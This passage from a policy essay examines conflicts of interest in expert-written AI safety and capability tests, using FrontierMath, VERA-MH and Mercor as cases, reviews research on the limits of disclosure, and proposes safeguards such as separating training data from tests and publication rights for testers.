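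None of these reports accuses Scale of leaking secrets or favouring Meta's models. In September 2025 Scale launched a public ranking of chatbots. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as the leaders, all of which compete with Meta's models. That is some evidence against crude favouritism, though it can't rule out subtler effects.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test that measures a model's capabilities rather than its safety, is the clearest public case of experts contributing to a test without knowing who was paying for it. The nonprofit Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI first publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support on December 20, the day OpenAI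 announced a record score for its o3 model.

Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

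The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many contributors hadn't known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. They took these precautions without knowing that an AI company would receive the problems.

Epoch AI's explanations aren't entirely consistent. Tamay Besiroglu replied to the post that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source". In its clarification, the group wrote that the agreement did allow it to tell contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. Both statements could be true if the contract only barred it from naming OpenAI. Besiroglu also said that some mathematicians had heard about funding from an unnamed lab. But in *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla,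 wrote that Epoch AI had disclosed the OpenAI relationship to contributors who explicitly asked. On either account, a mathematician who didn't ask could have written problems for OpenAI without knowing it.

Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that anyone could check whether it had kept to the agreement. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it by running it on many experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI was the only AI company with access, and Sevilla acknowledged that this had "diminished confidence" in its models' results. Epoch AI's lead mathematician thought the o3 score was genuine but said the group couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on unseen problems.

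Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access to them and tell all contributors who was paying. Clinicians who write conversations for a suicide-safety test would have the same reasons to want these promises, since a developer that can practise on the test may produce a chatbot that handles only those conversations well.

### Spring Health and VERA-MH

The conflicts of interest behind VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, are unusually easy to find because its validation study appeared in a medical journal. All ten authors declared that they worked for and held equity in Spring Care Inc. The study used Spring Health's staff and resources and had no outside funding. They also list individual interests, including consulting fees, shares in other health companies and three patent submissions on treating depression.

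Spring Health sells mental health services, so it could gain from a rule that chatbots must refer people to professionals to count as safe. The VERA-MH rubric gives its worst rating on one dimension to a chatbot that discourages human support or tries to replace it. But clinicians with nothing to gain may well want the same rule, and the rubric draws on clinical guidelines and outside comments. The declaration alone can't show whether the company's interests influenced the rubric.

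The declaration also covers only the authors. The six clinicians whose ratings validated the test were Spring Health employees too. Bentley and colleagues thank them in the acknowledgements but don't say whether the clinicians held equity. They do name the single employer as a limitation that may have raised agreement. They have also published the conversations, the ratings and each version of the rubric, so outside clinicians could rate the same conversations and compare the results.

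### Rules in medicine and finance

Medical journals mostly rely on declarations of conflicts of interest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 5,400 journals use a standard form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. The US Food and Drug Administration has a disclosure rule for clinical trials, Part 54 of its regulations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission restricts credit-rating agencies, mainly through its Rule 17g-5. These agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts and are often paid by those borrowers.

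| | Medical journals | FDA | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Authors | People who treat or evaluate trial participants, and their spouses and dependent children | Rating agencies and their analysts |
| Main interests | Support for the work; related jobs, fees, patents and shares over the past 36 months | Other payments from the sponsor above $25,000; shares above $50,000, or any stake in a private company; rights in the product; pay that depends on the result | Fees from the companies they rate; shares in them; advice to them; gifts |
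| Consequence | The journal publishes the declaration | The FDA can audit the data, ask for another study or disregard the results | The agency must disclose and manage some conflicts, and others bar it from issuing a rating |

The FDA's rule is the closest match for expert safety data because it covers the people who make the judgments. Under a similar rule, the six VERA-MH raters would have had to declare their interests. The journal form fits less well, partly because the version that John and colleagues reproduce has a question about financial relationships "in the bio-medical arena", and a psychiatrist might not think that included an AI company.

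The SEC's rule for credit rating agencies is the strictest of the three. A borrower may pay for its own rating, but an agency can't issue a rating for a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. An agency also can't rate a company's debt after advising the company on how to structure it, and the analysts who decide ratings can't negotiate fees.

A similar limit would probably force Mercor to stop ranking some of the best-known models, because it depends on a few large customers. Foundation-model companies supplied 91 percent of its gross revenue in the first half of 2026. At least ten of them would have had to share that spending for each to stay below 10 percent.

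### What disclosure achieves

Disclosure is the most common of these remedies, but it can make advice worse. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) paired 97 advisers with 97 people who had to estimate how many dots in a grid were filled. The advisers knew the answer was 409, while their partners could see only a tiny part of the grid. Partners earned $5 for an estimate within 10 dots of the answer. Advisers earned $5 if the estimate was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high.

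The advisers' advice was 29 dots too high on average when their pay stayed secret, and 92 dots too high when their partners knew about it. With disclosure, the partners trusted the advice less, but their own estimates were still 100 dots too high, compared with 14 without disclosure. An earlier paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), gave two explanations. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel entitled to act on it, and they may exaggerate because they expect their partners to discount their advice.

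The result changed when Sah and Loewenstein let advisers refuse the conflict and earn money for accurate estimates instead. Without disclosure, 63 percent chose the conflicted pay. When they had to disclose it, 33 percent did, and the average error in their advice fell from 62 dots to 8. In a third experiment, disclosure reduced the share from 39 to 16 percent. The payments were small and the task was artificial, but whether advisers can refuse a conflict plausibly matters for expert data too. A psychologist can turn down a bonus or sell her shares to avoid declaring them, but a vendor can't easily give up its biggest customers.

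Readers may also ignore a declared conflict of interest. John and colleagues ran a four-year trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in which 838 reviewers assessed real papers. Reviewers randomly chosen to see the authors' declarations gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from the others. Even when authors had declared a conflict, showing it to reviewers made no significant difference. The reviewers said conflicts were important and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests they had no clear guidance on how to do that.

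This trial measured only how reviewers responded, so it can't show whether having to declare conflicts of interest had deterred authors from taking them on. Evidence from psychiatry isn't encouraging. The editorial *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012) reports that nearly 70 percent of the task force for the DSM-5, psychiatry's main diagnostic manual, had ties to drug companies, up from 57 percent for the previous edition. The American Psychiatric Association had introduced a new conflict policy between the two editions.

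Experts often don't realise that an interest has affected them, so disclosure is harder to use. Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is obviously lying, and that medical bias is often unintentional. Even an honest psychiatrist couldn't tell a parent how much to discount her own ratings. A good rule therefore has to specify what happens after someone declares an interest.

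### Declaring interests and acting on them

For safety data, a declaration should name whoever paid for the work and list the experts' shares, jobs and recent payments from the companies involved. It should also list any competing products the experts sell and the vendor's sales to companies whose models it tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) proposes a "Financial Incentive Statement" for organisations that rank models. Paying 24 clinicians $110 an hour to spend 20 minutes each on a form would cost $880. An auditor could keep the named forms and publish only totals.

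The research on disclosure is the best argument against this rule, because a declaration may reassure people without making the ratings better. The developer could reduce that danger by deciding, before it recruits anyone, how each kind of declared interest would limit an expert's work. For example, a psychologist with shares in the developer could write test conversations but not rate replies. One who had consulted for it for a single day could rate replies if she didn't know which company's chatbot had written them.

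Journals could enforce the rule for studies they publish, but many safety tests never go to a journal. Developers could put the rule in their contracts with vendors. Developers are less likely to police their own interests, so large customers or a regulator would have to ask about those interests. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could also act if an advertisement hid an important connection between an expert and the company.

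### Telling experts what the work is for

Before accepting a project, an expert should know who is paying, who will see her work and whether it will train a model or test one. Vendors can disclose at least some of this. Mercor's adolescent mental health listing, for example, explains the benchmark's purpose but doesn't name the client. If the purpose changes, for instance because the client wants to train on the test conversations, the vendor should ask for the expert's consent again.

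The information takes almost no effort to provide, but some experts will refuse the work after reading it. Several people who commented on FrontierMath thought some contributors would have refused had they known. Losing them would slow recruitment, but the alternative is to get their work by withholding the information.

Developers can reasonably object that naming the client would reveal an unreleased product or tempt experts to give the answers the client wants. Where secrecy is necessary, the vendor could describe the client as "a company that sells companion chatbots" and name it once the product is public. Until then, the vendor could protect the ratings from bias by hiding which chatbot wrote each reply.

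University ethics boards may not be able to enforce a rule that clients describe themselves. Bentley and colleagues explain that the VERA-MH study didn't count as human subjects research, because employees were rating simulated conversations as part of their jobs. Professional associations could instead advise their members to refuse work from clients who won't describe themselves, and vendors that need clinicians would have to respond.

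### Separating training data from tests

Bansal and Maini show how a vendor that does both jobs could produce a biased ranking without being dishonest. They used the language models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as stand-ins for two companies' expert staff. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the two trained copies on 805 new questions.

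GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51 percent of the time. Claude preferred the GPT-4o-trained copy only 39 percent of the time and chose the one trained on Claude's answers the other 61 percent. Each copy therefore did better with the evaluator that supplied its training data. The researchers had no neutral evaluator, so the experiment can't show how much each evaluator contributed to the gap. Human experts may also be less attached to their own style than language models are. Maini has a possible interest here too, because the paper lists an affiliation with DatologyAI, which curates training data.

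Mercor has shown that its data can move a model up Mercor's own ranking. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, February 2026) reports on a model that Applied Compute trained on almost 2,000 Mercor tasks. The model came first in corporate law and fourth overall, while its base model was 17th. The trained model's scores on two tests of academic knowledge barely changed, though neither test involves office work.

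A strict version of the rule would stop a vendor from testing any behaviour for which it had sold the developer training data. A weaker version would let the same vendor do both if it used separate staff, experts and instructions. According to Gu, Scale AI won't sell or share the kind of data used in its live SEAL Showdown ranking until that data is more than 60 days old. This prevents developers from training on the newest conversations, but they could presumably buy older ones involving many of the same people.

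Using a second vendor means paying for its set-up. Training 20 clinicians for two hours at $110 an hour would cost $4,400, or about $6,600 with the vendor's mark-up, and would take some of the developer's time. Mercor would also say that the two jobs improve each other. Foody wrote in November that AI labs and ordinary businesses draw on the same experts and evaluation methods, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". The objection is serious, because people who have seen thousands of bad replies probably write better tests.

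Vendors can contribute their knowledge to a test without deciding its result. Experts who helped with training could suggest scenarios, and clinicians who hadn't worked on the training data could write the final rubric and rate the replies. The developer would have to check individual experts as well as companies, since the same psychologist may work for both vendors. Developers could enforce this separation when they buy data, and organisations that publish rankings could refuse tests that don't comply. A regulator could go further. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that regulation led accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting.

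### Dissent and publication

A developer that pays for several safety tests can mislead readers by publishing only the most flattering result. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 20 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer commissions five independent tests, the chance that the chatbot passes at least one is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent.

To prevent this, the developer could register each test publicly before seeing any results, as drug companies register clinical trials. The contract would let testers publish whatever they found and let individual experts add a signed or anonymous dissent. The medical journal editors' committee tells authors to avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. Epoch AI had part of this freedom, since it could publish any model's results on the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI owned.

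The rule would cause delay and some embarrassment, and developers might respond by commissioning fewer tests. Fewer tests would be the bigger worry, because a private test that leads a company to fix its chatbot is better than no test. The rule could therefore apply only to tests that a developer intends to use as public evidence of safety. The developer would have to declare that intention at the start and could never use an internal test in its advertising. It could have 30 days to remove personal details or dangerous instructions from a report, without changing the conclusions.

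Testers could enforce publication rights in court, though a small university group might not want to sue a large company. A funder or an independent registry could require these rights as a condition of its support, and publicly list tests whose results never appeared.

### Pay that doesn't depend on the result

No expert should earn more for calling a chatbot safe. Paying testers for each harmful reply they find is also a problem, because it gives them a reason to exaggerate. The FDA requires disclosure of pay that could be higher for a favourable outcome, including shares and royalties. Banning pay that depends on the result would be simple for ordinary rating work, where vendors can pay for time instead.

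Some bonuses improve the work. A red teamer who finds a rare and serious failure deserves a reward, and paying everyone by the hour may encourage people to stop at failures that are easy to find. A vendor could keep such bonuses and have an outside reviewer confirm each failure without knowing who found it or how much money was at stake. If the reviewer takes 15 minutes at $110 an hour, the check adds about $28 to the cost of a $200 bonus.

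Auditors could enforce a ban on tying experts' pay to their ratings by comparing payment records with the ratings. They would also need to check who got more work, because the promise of another contract can influence an expert as much as a bonus. The SEC's ban on analysts negotiating fees suggests a way to limit that influence. The manager who decides whether to keep a psychologist could see reviewers' assessments of her care and accuracy, but not whether her ratings had favoured the client. Vendors could also guarantee experts a minimum number of paid weeks, although this would leave vendors less flexible when a client stopped a project, and they would probably pass the cost on.

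### Fields with few qualified people

Strict rules could exclude most of the people who understand a subject. Suppose only 20 researchers can judge whether a model gives dangerous help with a particular pathogen, and 14 of them have worked for AI companies. The DSM-5 task force had the same proportion of members with ties to drug companies. Excluding all 14 would leave six, who might be less experienced, share one outlook or be too busy.

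The argument is much weaker for most mental health work. The United States has thousands of child psychologists, so a vendor that can find only ones with conflicts of interest may be looking in the wrong places. Before making an exception, the vendor should have to show whom it approached and why they were unavailable.

Where experts without conflicts really are scarce, the organisers could let conflicted experts explain the science and write scenarios, but give most of the votes to people without conflicts. If that is impossible, they could report the results with and without the conflicted votes. For example, a panel of nine might vote five to four that a reply is safe. If the six experts with ties to the developer voted four to two that it was safe, the other three voted two to one that it was unsafe. Three people are too few to show that the ties caused the difference, but the developer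 could no longer present the five-to-four vote as an independent finding.
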